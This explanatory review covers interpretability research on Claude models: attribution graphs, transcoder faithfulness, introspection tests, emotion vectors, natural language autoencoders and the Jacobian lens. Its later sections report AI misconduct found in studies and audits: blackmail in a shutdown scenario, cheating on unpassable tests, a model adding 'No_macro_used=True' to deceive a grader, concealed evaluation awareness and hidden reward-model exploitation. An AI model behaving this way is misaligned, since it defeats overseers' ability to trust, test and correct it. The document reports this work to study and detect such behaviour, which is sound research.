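Lindsey and colleagues estimated that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This figure is rough, because they judged for themselves what was satisfying and said it was difficult to quantify. They described the published cases as successes and a biased sample. Each case showed that a mechanism exists in some context but not how common it is. Even the successful graphs captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

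They also argued that such case studies are the best way to judge a method, just as a microscope's value depends on what people discover with it. That standard is reasonable for an exploratory tool, but less helpful to someone, such as an auditor, who has to know how a model handled one particular prompt and can't choose an easier one.

### Why a head attends where it does

Many of the failures involved attention, because the graphs treat attention patterns as fixed and don't explain how the model computes them. In July 2025, Kamath and colleagues wrote that this made the graphs useless for many prompts.

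One example is the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Haiku continues with "Sally". The original graph had a strong edge from the first "Sally" to the answer, which explains very little beyond the fact that Haiku attended to the first "Sally".

The missing information is in the attention score xᵀWy, where W is the head's QK circuit, x is the residual stream at the attending position (the query side) and y is the stream at the other position (the key side). If sparse autoencoders describe each stream as a sum of features, then

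score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ (vᵢᵀ W vⱼ) + terms for biases and reconstruction errors

where aᵢ is the activation of feature i on the query side, bⱼ is the activation of feature j on the key side, and each v is a feature's direction. The score is bilinear, meaning that it is linear in each side when the other is held fixed. Each term therefore belongs to one pair of features, and researchers can list the pairs by size. The team calls these terms QK attributions.

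In a variant of the prompt, the aunt is called Mary Sue and the text ends in "Aunt Mary". Suppose, with invented numbers, that the query side has a "Mary" feature with activation 2 and a feature for names of aunts and uncles with activation 1. On the key side, "Sue" has a feature for "the token after Mary" with activation 1.5 and the same aunt-and-uncle feature with activation 2. If the weights between the matching pairs are 0.8 and 0.5, and the other pairs have none, the score is

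2 × 1.5 × 0.8 + 1 × 2 × 0.5 = 2.4 + 1.0 = 3.4

Without the "Mary" feature, the score would fall to 1.0. Kamath and colleagues found that these two matches and several others worked independently in Haiku.

The researchers also needed to know which heads were responsible for each edge. Between transcoder features several layers apart, the number of possible routes through heads grows exponentially with the distance. They therefore built new graphs from sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer, with edges only between neighbouring layers. The contribution of head h to an edge from feature s to feature t is then

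aₛ aₜ (vₜᵀ OVₕ vₛ) × (attention from t's position to s's position)

Transcoders had made the steps through MLP layers linear. The new graphs no longer had this linearity, so an edge through an MLP layer may hold only for the prompt being analyzed.

In the Aunt Sally example, the new graphs showed that the important heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the aunt-and-uncle feature from the key side of these heads, which make up about 3 to 10% of all heads, Haiku suggested generic aunt names instead of "Sally". Earlier heads had marked "Sally" as following "Aunt". Together, the earlier and later heads carry out the two-step induction mechanism from 2021, with features in place of tokens.

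In March, the team had guessed that some attention heads turn a word into its opposite, because features for "small" somehow led to features for "large". The new method supported this guess. When the researchers suppressed features for "opposite" on the query side, Haiku answered with synonyms of "petit", such as "faible", instead of its opposite, "grand".

The most surprising result was how the model checked whether a banana is yellow. One set of heads attended from the colour to "banana" when the two matched, and another did so when they did not. Kamath and colleagues had expected the model to recall the colour of bananas and compare it with "yellow", but they found little sign of this. When they weakened a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one in the input to both sets of heads, the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". The same heads also seemed to check whether 18 + 5 is 23 without first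 computing the sum.

The repair is only partial, because explaining one position's score does not fully explain why the head attended to that position over others. The attention pattern depends on competition between positions. In a multiple-choice question, Kamath and colleagues found that heads attended to the option that carried a "correct answer" feature, and they could change the model's choice by moving this feature to another option. But they could not determine how the model decided which option was correct, because error nodes hid the relevant inputs.

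### The right output by the wrong steps

Even a graph that explained every attention score could describe a computation that the model does not perform. If a transcoder reaches the right output by a different method from the model's, it may go wrong on unfamiliar inputs. In August, Olah (2025) wrote in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* that he had underestimated how much changed with the move from sparse autoencoders to transcoders.

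Olah demonstrated this with the absolute-value task that the team used in 2022. His network handles each input separately, and a transcoder trained on random inputs learned the same method. He then made 5% of the training inputs identical, with a 1 in the first three places and zeros elsewhere. The transcoder learned an extra feature that recognised this input and produced the whole output for it. Such a feature lowers the sparsity penalty, because the transcoder can use one active feature instead of three.

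For example, a feature might compute ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) and write the result to the first three outputs. For the input (1, 1, 1) it gives (1, 1, 1), which is correct. For (0.5, 1, 1) it gives (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), whereas the real network gives (0.5, 1, 1) because it handles each of the three inputs separately.

The two methods differ in their Jacobians, the tables of how much each output changes with each input. When Olah penalised the difference between the transcoder's Jacobian and the network's, the memorising feature disappeared. He did not claim this was the ideal solution. In a real model, superposition probably blurs the Jacobian, so a transcoder should not match it perfectly.

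Outsiders could look for such problems in public models using *circuit-tracer*, which participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme developed and the company released in May 2025. Neuronpedia hosts replications, and Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* applied the method to a mechanism that researchers already understood, so the results could be compared with a known answer. Neuronpedia's *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* announced circuit tracing that includes attention.

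**A two-step circuit rewritten as one step.** The sharpest outside criticism concerns cross-layer transcoders. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, which ICML, a machine-learning conference, lists for 2026, starts from a network whose weights the researchers set by hand. It has four inputs, a, b, c and d, each either 1 or −1, and determines whether a differs from b *and* c differs from d. It does this in two steps:

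1. The first layer computes e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1), g = ReLU(c − d − 1) and h = ReLU(d − c − 1). If a and b differ, either e or f is 1. If c and d differ, either g or h is 1.
2. The second layer computes i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1), which is 1 only if both pairs differ.

The researchers trained a CLT on all 16 possible inputs. It reconstructed both layers perfectly, but when the sparsity penalty was strong enough, none of its second-layer features was ever active. Its first-layer features worked as a lookup table. Four of them each responded to one of the four inputs whose answer is yes, and directly wrote the results of both layers.

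A simplified version of such a feature is T = ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3). It equals 1 for the input (1, −1, 1, −1) and 0 for the other 15. It can write 1 to e and g in the first layer's output, and 1 to i in the second layer's. Three similar features cover the other three inputs. The table compares i in the original network with i in this shortcut:

| Test | Original | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Input (1, −1, 1, −1) | 1 | 1 |
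| Input (1, −1, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| Input (1, −1, 1, −1), but e does not reach the second layer | 0 | 1 |
| Input (2, −1, 1, 1), outside the training range | 1 | 0 |

In the third row, the original network fails because its second layer needs e. The shortcut never uses e to compute i, so blocking e doesn't change i. An attribution graph built on the shortcut would show the inputs causing e and, separately, the inputs causing i, with no edge from e to i.

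One reader objected that unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs, and suggested testing inputs other than 1 and −1. The researchers answered that two different circuits can give the same outputs even on new inputs. For example, the simplified shortcut gives the same i as the original for all values between −1 and 1, and fails only outside that range. Testing more inputs is therefore useful but may not be enough, whereas intervening between the layers reveals the difference immediately.

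The training loss encourages such shortcuts because, once a first-layer feature is active, letting it also write to later layers adds little to the penalty. The penalty depends on the length of the single vector formed by joining the feature's writes to every layer. If a feature writes with length 1 to each of four layers, that vector has length √4 = 2, whereas four separate features with the same activation would have a total length of 4.

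The researchers also compared the two designs on real models. In a CLT they trained on GPT-2 small, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while per-layer transcoders trained the same way had similar numbers in every layer. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the direct contributions to the answer came from the first two layers in the CLT graphs but were spread evenly across layers in the per-layer graphs. The Gemma comparison is weaker because different groups had trained the transcoders, so the difference may not be due to the design alone.

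They also examined how Gemma recites the MIT License, a standard software licence, at the point where "sell" follows a list of other verbs. The per-layer graph contained features for lists of present-tense verbs, which fired on 11 of 20 new prompts with such lists and on none of 20 control prompts. Suppressing these features changed "sell" to "selling". The CLT graph had no counterpart and made the sentence look purely memorised. The researchers acknowledged that the CLT graph could be accurate for this prompt and the per-layer graph wrong, since nobody knows Gemma's true circuit.

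The toy example proves that a CLT can skip a real step even when its reconstruction is perfect. But with only 16 possible inputs, a lookup table is unusually small, and one might not be feasible in a language model. The researchers preferred to fix the problem by separately penalising the length of the vector written to each layer. They had not tested this, but a commenter who tried something similar on Qwen 3 saw little change in how active features were distributed over the layers.

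Abandoning transcoders does not necessarily solve the problem. Gao and colleagues trained transformers in which most weights are zero, so that their circuits would be small enough to read. In *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a participant in Anthropic's fellowship programme replicated the main results but presented evidence that the extracted circuits do not match the models' actual computations either.

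### Too many small pieces

The addition graph may also have missed a simpler method. It contained a separate feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9, and a complete table of this kind needs 55 features, one for each pair of final digits. The model may instead use ten rotations, one for each digit. Suppose it represents the digits as points on a circle, 36 degrees apart. Adding 6 then means rotating by 216 degrees, whatever the other digit is. Starting from 9, at 324 degrees, this gives 540 degrees, which is the same as 180 degrees, the position of 5.

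Earlier research had suggested that language models do represent numbers in some such geometric way. Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, therefore tried replacing the transcoder with a network that learns transformations:

f(x) = Σₜ φ(eₜ · x − bₜ) × UₜVₜx

Here x is the input to the MLP layer. The first factor determines whether transform t is active and how strongly, much like the activation of a transcoder feature. The transform multiplies x by the matrix UₜVₜ, so the direction it writes depends on x, whereas a transcoder feature writes a fixed direction. Each matrix has a limited rank (the number of independent directions it can write to), between 32 and 512 in Haiku, which keeps the number of parameters manageable.

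With the same number of active units, the smallest of these networks reconstructed a middle layer of Haiku better than transcoders trained with 1,024 times as much compute. In the 18-layer research model, the networks' Jacobians were also closer to the original layer's than the transcoders' were, and the transcoders became less faithful as they grew. The rank of a transcoder's Jacobian cannot exceed the number of active features, so the transcoder misses many of the ways the real layer responds to small changes.

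This comparison favors the transforms, however, because it counts active units, and a single active transform can do as much as hundreds of transcoder features. The researchers found it about as easy to tell when a transform is active as to interpret a feature, but much harder to tell what the transform does. Some transforms seemed redundant, such as a "France" transform that connected a "France" feature to a "Paris" feature. The researchers called the work preliminary and did not claim that transforms should replace transcoders. Another group had independently published a very similar design, the Mixture of Decoders.

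**A curve instead of ten features.** *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, October 2025) gave the clearest case of features cutting up something continuous. It studied how Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text. The model receives only tokens, so it has to work out how many characters the current line contains, how long the lines are, and whether the next word will fit. The researchers wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, and by the third line Haiku reliably broke lines in the right places.

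An attribution graph showed the main steps in predicting a newline. Features for the current position and the line width activated features for the number of characters left in the line. These combined with features for the next word to produce the prediction. Ten features tracked the character count, each over a limited range. For example, one was active between about 35 and 55 characters and another between about 45 and 65.

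The overlap suggested that the features were pieces of a single object. The researchers averaged the residual stream for every count from 1 to 150 and found that six dimensions captured 95% of the variation between these averages. In those dimensions, the averages lay along a twisting curve, which is a one-dimensional manifold because a single number specifies each point on it. The ten features marked positions along the curve, and a mixture of two or three neighbouring features approximated any point between them well.

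To test whether Haiku uses the curve, the researchers took a prompt whose last line was 42 characters long and replaced the model's representation of the count with the average representation for a different count. They changed only those six dimensions, and this was enough to change whether Haiku broke the line. Removing the six dimensions mainly damaged predictions of newlines.

The geometry also explained how Haiku estimates the number of characters remaining in a line, which had been unclear from the features. Haiku represents the line width on a second curve. Some attention heads rotate one curve to line up with the other at a particular offset, so their attention scores are high when a certain number of characters remain. Several heads with different offsets together give a precise estimate. A description in terms of features would be a long list of connections between particular counts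 and particular widths.

Gurnee and colleagues regard the discrete features and the curve as equivalent descriptions, so the result does not show that the features were wrong, but they call the extra pieces a "complexity tax" on the interpretation. They had first tried to study the task without an attribution graph and made little progress, partly because they were looking for quantities that the model does not represent cleanly. The features helped them work out what to look for. But the number of character-count features, ten, describes the dictionary more than the model, which has one curve, so counting features is a poor way to count the things a model represents.

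Researchers spent a great deal of time describing the curve, and they could do so because they knew which quantity to measure. No comparable method exists yet for finding curves and surfaces that represent something nobody has thought of. An outside study, *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, found similar features in open models, each most active at a certain position in the line. It also found that automatically generated labels often missed the features' role in counting.

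### Heads with more than one function

In the studies of attention and line breaks, the researchers named heads after what those heads did on one task. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (May 2026) checked some of these names with *HeadVis*, an interactive tool that shows how a head behaves across a large sample of text and computes QK attributions for any pair of tokens.

One of the heads that measure line width has three functions. It attends from a newline to the previous one, as the team had found in 2025. It also connects the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776", and joins the pieces of long words. A head can therefore be polysemantic, like a neuron. For years, the head attended strongly only from 1000 to 1986, a limit that was not apparent from the individual examples.

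The head that picked the correct answer in multiple-choice questions held up better, although none of its strongest-activating examples were multiple-choice questions. It seems to retrieve whatever content the model has marked as relevant, including in dialogues and classification tasks. Luger and colleagues guessed that this is one general function but were not fully convinced, because they could not state it precisely enough to test it.

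A third head was even harder to explain. The researchers tested it on 185 sentences that each said five cities were in the same country, when one was actually elsewhere. In 98% of them, the head attended most from the country's name to the city that didn't belong. In ordinary text, the researchers often could not tell whether the head was doing the same thing. They understood one puzzling example only after discovering that an earlier head had placed a feature for Zambia on the word "a".

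In 2022 the team suggested that induction heads might match abstract properties as well as identical tokens. Luger and colleagues later used HeadVis to find one that matches rhymes. After "gleam", it attends to the newline that followed "dream" and predicts another newline. Its QK circuit matches the vowel sounds, while its OV circuit copies just as it would in a head that matches identical tokens.

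The team released the code for the tool's interface. By June 2026, Neuronpedia offered the interface for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models (Lin and Chanin, 2026, *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*), so outsiders can now check whether a case study describes a head's behavior correctly.

### From one prompt to the whole model

All the graphs described so far cover single prompts, which keeps most interference weights out of them. Researchers who want to describe a model's general behavior have to deal with these weights. Olah and colleagues wrote in July 2025 that analyzing whole models might depend on whether these weights can be ignored.

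They studied the question in toy networks that store 100 features in 20 dimensions. For each weight between two features, they measured how much the loss changed when they removed it. Removing a useful weight increased the loss, while removing an interference weight barely changed the loss or lowered it. When they trained a second network from a different random start, the useful weights were similar in both networks, but the interference weights were not.

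In a more complicated toy network, useful weights and accidental "interference weights" overlapped in size, so discarding the small ones would not have separated them. Testing every weight is impossible in a large model, because ten million features have 100 trillion possible connections. Olah and colleagues therefore compared estimates that take less computation, such as how often and how strongly a connection is active. They thought alignment researchers could probably ignore interference weights. These weights do affect the model's output, and one hypothesis is that they help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a network fail.

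In 2026, the team looked for interference weights in a real language model, a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters (*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*). They replaced its MLP layer with a transcoder and multiplied out all the connections between tokens, positions, features and logits, which gave about 331 million virtual weights.

A large weight can be misleading. For example, the model can complete the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", where "E" has to follow the token "IN". But the largest direct weight from "IN" goes to "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight affects the output, it makes the prediction worse. When the researchers ranked the weights by how much each one changes the model's output probabilities, "utions" dropped far down the list and "E" rose to second place. Some of the weights with a large effect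 still made predictions worse, but most of the top-ranked ones improved them.

Much of the interference was easy to remove. Deleting the least effective 70% of virtual weights raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, and deleting 85% raised it by 0.1 nats. This confirms in a trained transformer what the team had previously shown only in toy networks. But the remaining 15% still amounts to about 50 million weights, roughly 17 times the model's parameter count. Even a strict selection of the most effective and helpful weights was larger than the original model. Interference is therefore only part of why whole models are hard to read, and the researchers suspected that progress now depends more on finding better units than on filtering the weights between existing ones.

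## Late 2025 to 2026: describing internal states in words

Between October 2025 and July 2026, Anthropic's researchers published four large studies of what Claude models represent. They used several methods other than attribution graphs to find these representations. Two of the studies averaged activations to get a direction for each concept. Another trained language models to translate activations into text, and the last used a matrix that turns an activation into a list of words. Researchers still used features and attribution graphs, mainly to check hypotheses and audit new models.

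The questions were also broader. An attribution graph explains one answer to one prompt, whereas these studies were about general properties of a model, such as whether it can report on its own internal state.

### Can a model report on its internal state?

A model's description of itself is weak evidence on its own. In the team's addition example, Haiku claimed to have carried the 1, although its graph showed a different method. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, checked such reports by putting a known concept into a model's activations:

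1. He gave the model a prompt such as "Tell me about bread" and recorded the activation just before the response. He did the same with other words and subtracted their average, which left a vector for "bread".
2. He told the model that he might inject thoughts into its activations, and asked whether it detected one.
3. While the model answered, he added a multiple of the vector to the residual stream at one layer.

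A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before it named the concept. Otherwise it could have worked out the concept by reading its own words. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the model. When Lindsey injected nothing, the production models reported no injected thoughts in 100 trials, so the true rate of false alarms is probably below 3%.

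To check whether the vectors simply made the model more likely to say yes, Lindsey injected them while asking unrelated questions to which the model normally answers no. The number of yes answers did not rise. To check whether the model might claim a detection only so that it could mention the concept, he also tried a prompt that let it talk about any concept if it detected nothing. It still detected the injection in 18% of 50 trials.

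In another experiment, Lindsey wrote a random word such as "bread" into the conversation as if the model had said it, then asked whether the model had intended to say it. Opus 4.1 usually called it an accident. If he injected the "bread" vector into the activations before that word, the model more often said it had intended the word, and sometimes invented a reason for it. Injecting the vector after the word did not have this effect, which suggests the model's answer depends on what it had represented earlier. The layer that worked best for detecting injected thoughts was ineffective here, so the two abilities probably have different mechanisms.

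A success rate of 20% shows that the ability exists, but it is far too low to rely on a model's reports about itself. Even a successful report may contain invented details. Lindsey could only speculate about the mechanisms, and one candidate was a kind of attention head that checks whether two things match, like those in the team's banana example. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, a follow-up by Macar, Yang and colleagues, including Lindsey, again found no false positives across a range of prompts. Detection was strongest when the model played its usual assistant character, so the paper attributed the ability largely to the training that follows pretraining.

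### Emotion concepts

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) also made their vectors by averaging. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write about 205,000 short stories in which a character feels a particular emotion, 12 for each combination of 100 topics and 171 emotion words. For each emotion, they averaged the residual stream over its stories and subtracted the average over all emotions. They then removed the directions along which activations varied most in emotionally neutral text, because these had sometimes affected the results.

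The vectors responded to more than emotional words. In the sentence "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain", their activations changed with the dose. They also predicted which activities Sonnet said it preferred. The researchers had Sonnet choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities and calculated a chess-style Elo score for each activity. Activation of the "blissful" vector correlated with these scores at 0.71, and activation of the "hostile" vector at −0.74. Adding the "blissful" vector while Sonnet read about an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303.

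The most striking results came from a test in which Claude learns from emails that a man named Kyle is about to have it shut down, and that he is having an affair. The researchers added or subtracted emotion vectors at 5% of the typical length of the residual stream:

| Intervention | Rate of blackmail |
|---|---|
| Towards "desperate" | 72% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% |
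| Towards "calm" | 0% |

Adding either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, so the effect depends on more than whether the mood is good or bad. Adding "angry" increased blackmail only up to a point. At high strengths, Claude told the whole company about the affair and so lost its leverage.

On programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass, Claude cheated about 5% of the time when the researchers subtracted the "desperate" vector and about 70% of the time when they added it. In one of these transcripts, Claude cheated even though its text showed no sign of desperation.

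Sofroniew and colleagues stressed that none of this implies that the model has feelings. The evidence comes from steering rather than attribution graphs. It shows that a direction can change behaviour a great deal, but not which steps produce the change or how often the direction causes such behaviour when nobody intervenes.

### Asking a model about activations

Researchers have to choose a concept in advance to make a vector for it by averaging. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) instead trained a language model to answer questions about activations. Most of them worked outside Anthropic, but the four Anthropic authors later worked on natural language autoencoders.

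An activation oracle typically starts as a copy of the model under study. The researchers insert activations from that model into the oracle's first layer and fine-tune the oracle on three tasks:

- answering questions about activations from conversations in which the model had special instructions, such as to act like a pirate
- answering yes-or-no questions about a text, for example whether it is positive
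- predicting the words just before or after the token from which the activation came

The last task needs no labels, so researchers can generate as much training data as they like. The finished oracles matched or beat the best earlier methods on three of four auditing tasks. For one task, the researchers used a model trained to give hints about a secret word without revealing it. They gave the oracle one of this model's activations and asked, "What is the secret word?"

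On its alignment website, Anthropic called oracles "fundamentally non-mechanistic" and contrasted them with its main approach to interpretability. It also warned that an oracle may draw conclusions that the model has not. For example, a model may have represented several facts about a user without inferring that the user is Irish, and the oracle might make that inference itself. Later tests in *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* support this concern. When researchers asked oracles about topics that Chinese models censor, the answers came mostly from what the oracle had learned in its own pretraining. When a logic puzzle lacked a key piece of information, the oracle could not identify what confused the model.

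### How a natural language autoencoder works

An oracle also needs a question, and auditors often don't know what to ask. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues removed this requirement in May 2026 with the natural language autoencoder (NLA). Like a sparse autoencoder, it compresses an activation and then reconstructs it, but the compressed form is a passage of text. It consists of two language models with the same architecture as the target model:

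- The **activation verbalizer** receives a fixed prompt asking it to describe a vector. One token in the prompt is a placeholder, and the researchers replace its embedding with the activation h, multiplied by a constant. The verbalizer then writes an explanation z of up to about 500 tokens.
- The **activation reconstructor** receives only the text z. It has the target's layers up to the one that h came from. A learned linear map with a bias turns its final activation into ĥ, an estimate of h.

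The researchers scale all activations to length 1 and train both models to minimise the average squared error:

L = E‖h − ĥ‖²

As with the sparse autoencoders for Claude 3 Sonnet, they report how much of the variance in the activations the reconstruction explains.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, because the researchers know which activation it should produce. Gradients cannot pass through the verbalizer's choice of words, so the researchers trained it with reinforcement learning. In their version for open models, the verbalizer writes several explanations of the same activation. An explanation gets a higher reward if the reconstructor can rebuild the activation from it more accurately, and training makes the better explanations more likely. A penalty keeps the verbalizer from changing too much.

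When the verbalizer and reconstructor started as plain copies of the target model, the verbalizer wrote nonsense because it had never received a middle-layer activation as input. To fix this, the researchers cut off texts at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 what a language model would be "thinking about" there. They then trained the verbalizer to write Opus's summary from the activation, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary. This training brought the explained variance to 30–40%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 60–80%.

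The explanations therefore begin as imitations of Opus 4.5's guesses about what a model might be thinking. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledged that this introduces unknown biases. Training then mainly rewards accurate reconstruction, and nothing in the objective rewards an explanation for being true or understandable to a person.

### Testing the explanations

The two models could develop a private code, in which the reconstructor decodes the text differently from how a human would read it. To test for this, the researchers paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the text's ordinary meaning.

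They also tested whether the explanations contained information that should be in the activation. Scores on five tests rose during training in all three Claude models, though sometimes only a little. For example, the score for Opus 4.6 on a classification test rose from 83% to 86%. A language model with access to the original text would probably do well on all five, so the tests are better for tracking progress in training than for judging the method's value.

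Stronger evidence comes from editing an explanation and changing what the model does. The researchers returned to the couplet about the carrot, this time with Opus 4.6. At the newline after "grab it", the NLA's explanation repeatedly mentioned a rabbit. They replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese", and ran both versions through the reconstructor. If Δ is the difference between the two resulting vectors, they changed the activation at the newline to

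h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

where α sets the strength. With a large enough α, Opus stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The intervention worked only about half the time, and some of the results were garbled. It could also have worked just by making words about mice more likely.

Another experiment avoids that problem. The researchers told Opus in its instructions that even numbers earn a reward, then asked it for an odd number. It almost always gave an even one, without mentioning the reward. When they changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations and steered Opus with the resulting difference, it gave odd numbers more often. The edit didn't include the answer or whether it was odd or even, so this is better evidence that the explanation described something the model used. But the behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce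 it through Anthropic's public interface.

### How the explanations can mislead

NLA explanations often contain made-up claims. For a text about Korean historical records, one explanation named a chronicle that the text did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 to check the explanations' claims against the original texts. Claims about the general theme were more often true than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more often true than isolated ones. The share of false claims stayed about the same throughout training.

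The reconstructor is only of limited use for finding the false claims. Deleting a true claim from an explanation usually hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether an individual claim was true.

All these checks test claims about the input, which anyone can look up. NLAs are interesting for their claims about the model's internal states, and there is no text to compare those with. Like an oracle, the verbalizer could also make inferences that the target model did not. It receives less information than an oracle, only a single activation and no question, but a researcher still can't tell which part of the activation led to a given sentence.

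NLAs also require a lot of compute. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, the reinforcement learning took 1.5 days on 16 H100 chips. Explaining each token of a 10,000-token transcript would produce about 5 million tokens, and the researchers considered much longer transcripts impractical.

### NLAs in audits

Anthropic used NLAs when it tested Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one such transcript, the explanations mentioned Russian at points in the prompt before the word "vodka". When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", Opus still answered in Russian. They suspected that some training prompts had been translated into English while their responses had not, and later found such examples in the data. This is the most convincing of the NLA cases because the explanations led the researchers to a problem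 they could confirm by checking the training data.

In another case, Opus used a calculation tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. Opus reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The explanations suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool and relied on that answer. To check this, the researchers built an attribution graph from sparse-autoencoder features. The graph supported the explanations, but also showed that Opus drew on both numbers and that a feature for "ends in 91" outweighed one for "ends in 92".

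Anthropic also used NLAs for a system card, the document it publishes about a model's abilities and safety tests. The card for Claude Mythos Preview, published before the NLA paper of 7 May 2026, describes a training task in which the model was not allowed to use macros. The model used one anyway and added the line "No_macro_used=True" to its script. According to the NLA's explanations, the model was thinking about how a grader would judge the script and intended the line to mislead it, though it mentioned neither in its output.

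A model may also behave well in a safety test because it recognises the test. The researchers took 50 random tokens from each response by Opus 4.6 and flagged the response if the explanation for any of them referred to an evaluation. They flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding transcripts, both of which were about designing evaluations. They flagged more than 5% of responses in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10, Opus never mentioned being tested.

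Because a single explanation is enough to flag a response, the measure is sensitive to errors. If one explanation in a thousand were wrongly positive, and errors were independent, about 5% of responses would be flagged by mistake. The measure can also miss awareness. On the blackmail test it detected less than Opus openly expressed, apparently because the 50 tokens seldom included the relevant passage. The measure rose when the researchers steered Opus towards thinking it was being tested, and tended to fall when they made the prompts more realistic. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommended using it to compare tests, not to estimate how strongly a model suspects it is being tested.

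Finally, they tested whether NLAs help an automated auditor find a hidden problem. They used a version of Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had trained on documents about a fictional Oxford study of biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's responses during training. Further training had taught it to exploit these biases and hide this. Auditors with an NLA could trace the model's behavior to these biases without access to the training data, whereas sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. The NLA had not been trained on the documents about the fictional study, but it had started as a copy of the target model, which had been trained on them.

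The result depended on which layer's activations the NLA read. An NLA trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases but not reward models. NLAs also raised the success rate of auditors that could search all the training data. They gave no benefit when auditors could search only the pretraining data, where a simple search often found the fictional study almost immediately.

### The Jacobian lens and the "global workspace"

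In July 2026, the team introduced the Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026). This tool describes an activation with a list of words and needs no second language model. It measures which words the activation makes a model more likely to produce, now or later in the text.

If h is the residual stream at some layer and position, a small change to h affects the final layer at that position and all later ones. The researchers computed the Jacobian, the matrix of these effects, for many pairs of positions in 1,000 texts and averaged the results into one matrix J per layer. The lens is then

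softmax(U · norm(Jh))

where U is the unembedding matrix and norm is the model's usual rescaling. The result is a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the researchers read the highest-scoring ones.

An older tool, the logit lens, applies U directly to h. This works poorly in early layers, where the model may represent a concept along a different direction from the one it uses at the end. Suppose later layers usually turn direction A into direction B, and U maps B to "spider". The logit lens would miss the concept in an activation along A, but the Jacobian lens would find it. Averaging over many texts removes effects specific to one context, such as when a prompt happens to connect a concept to an unrelated word.

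When the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and "introspect deeply", it simply counted. In the middle layers, the lens gave words such as "halfway" and "done", and also "thoughts" and "consciousness". The lens's output was mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model, and in the last few layers it was the next token.

Gurnee and colleagues gave the name J-space to activations that combine a few of these word directions. They had looked only for representations the model could put into words, but found that the model also used them to reason. When they suppressed the J-space, Sonnet could still write fluently and understand its input, but struggled with more complex reasoning. They compared their findings with global workspace theory in neuroscience, which holds that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once. They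 took no position on whether Claude has experiences, and noted that a transformer lacks the feedback loops the theory describes in the brain.

The comparison also led them to predict that, if a model reasons with the same representations it uses to speak, training what it would say should change how it thinks. They trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour also improved when nobody interrupted it, and removing the new word directions mostly undid the improvement. This result supports the theory more strongly than the word lists do, because the test could have contradicted the theory.

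The lens is limited because it works best for concepts that correspond to a single token and treats the effect of an activation as linear. Unlike an NLA, it can't produce a made-up explanation, but someone still has to decide what a list such as "fake, fictional" means. Outside evaluation has begun, though it is not fully independent. Anthropic invited commentaries from several experts, including Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they noted that Anthropic was still revising the paper during their exchanges with Lindsey, partly in response to their questions. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example of the lens on an open model.

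### What became of features and graphs

Sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs became part of a larger set of tools. In the June 2026 *Circuits Updates*, Kevin Der, Harish Kamath and Ben Thompson described how the team uses them in safety work. Researchers find features that are active in a worrying transcript, then use them as probes to monitor other transcripts or as parts of an attribution graph. The large number of active features makes this difficult. If 100 are active at each token, a 1,000-token response has 100,000 feature activations, many of them about grammar or particular words.

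Der, Kamath and Thompson therefore averaged the residual stream over each message and trained a sparse autoencoder on the averages. They tested this method on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model. In one example, the assistant wrongly gives 95 instead of 88 as the highest number below 100 without a 9. The strongest features of an ordinary autoencoder were about digits and arithmetic, while the strongest feature of the autoencoder trained on averages was about wrong answers to number puzzles.

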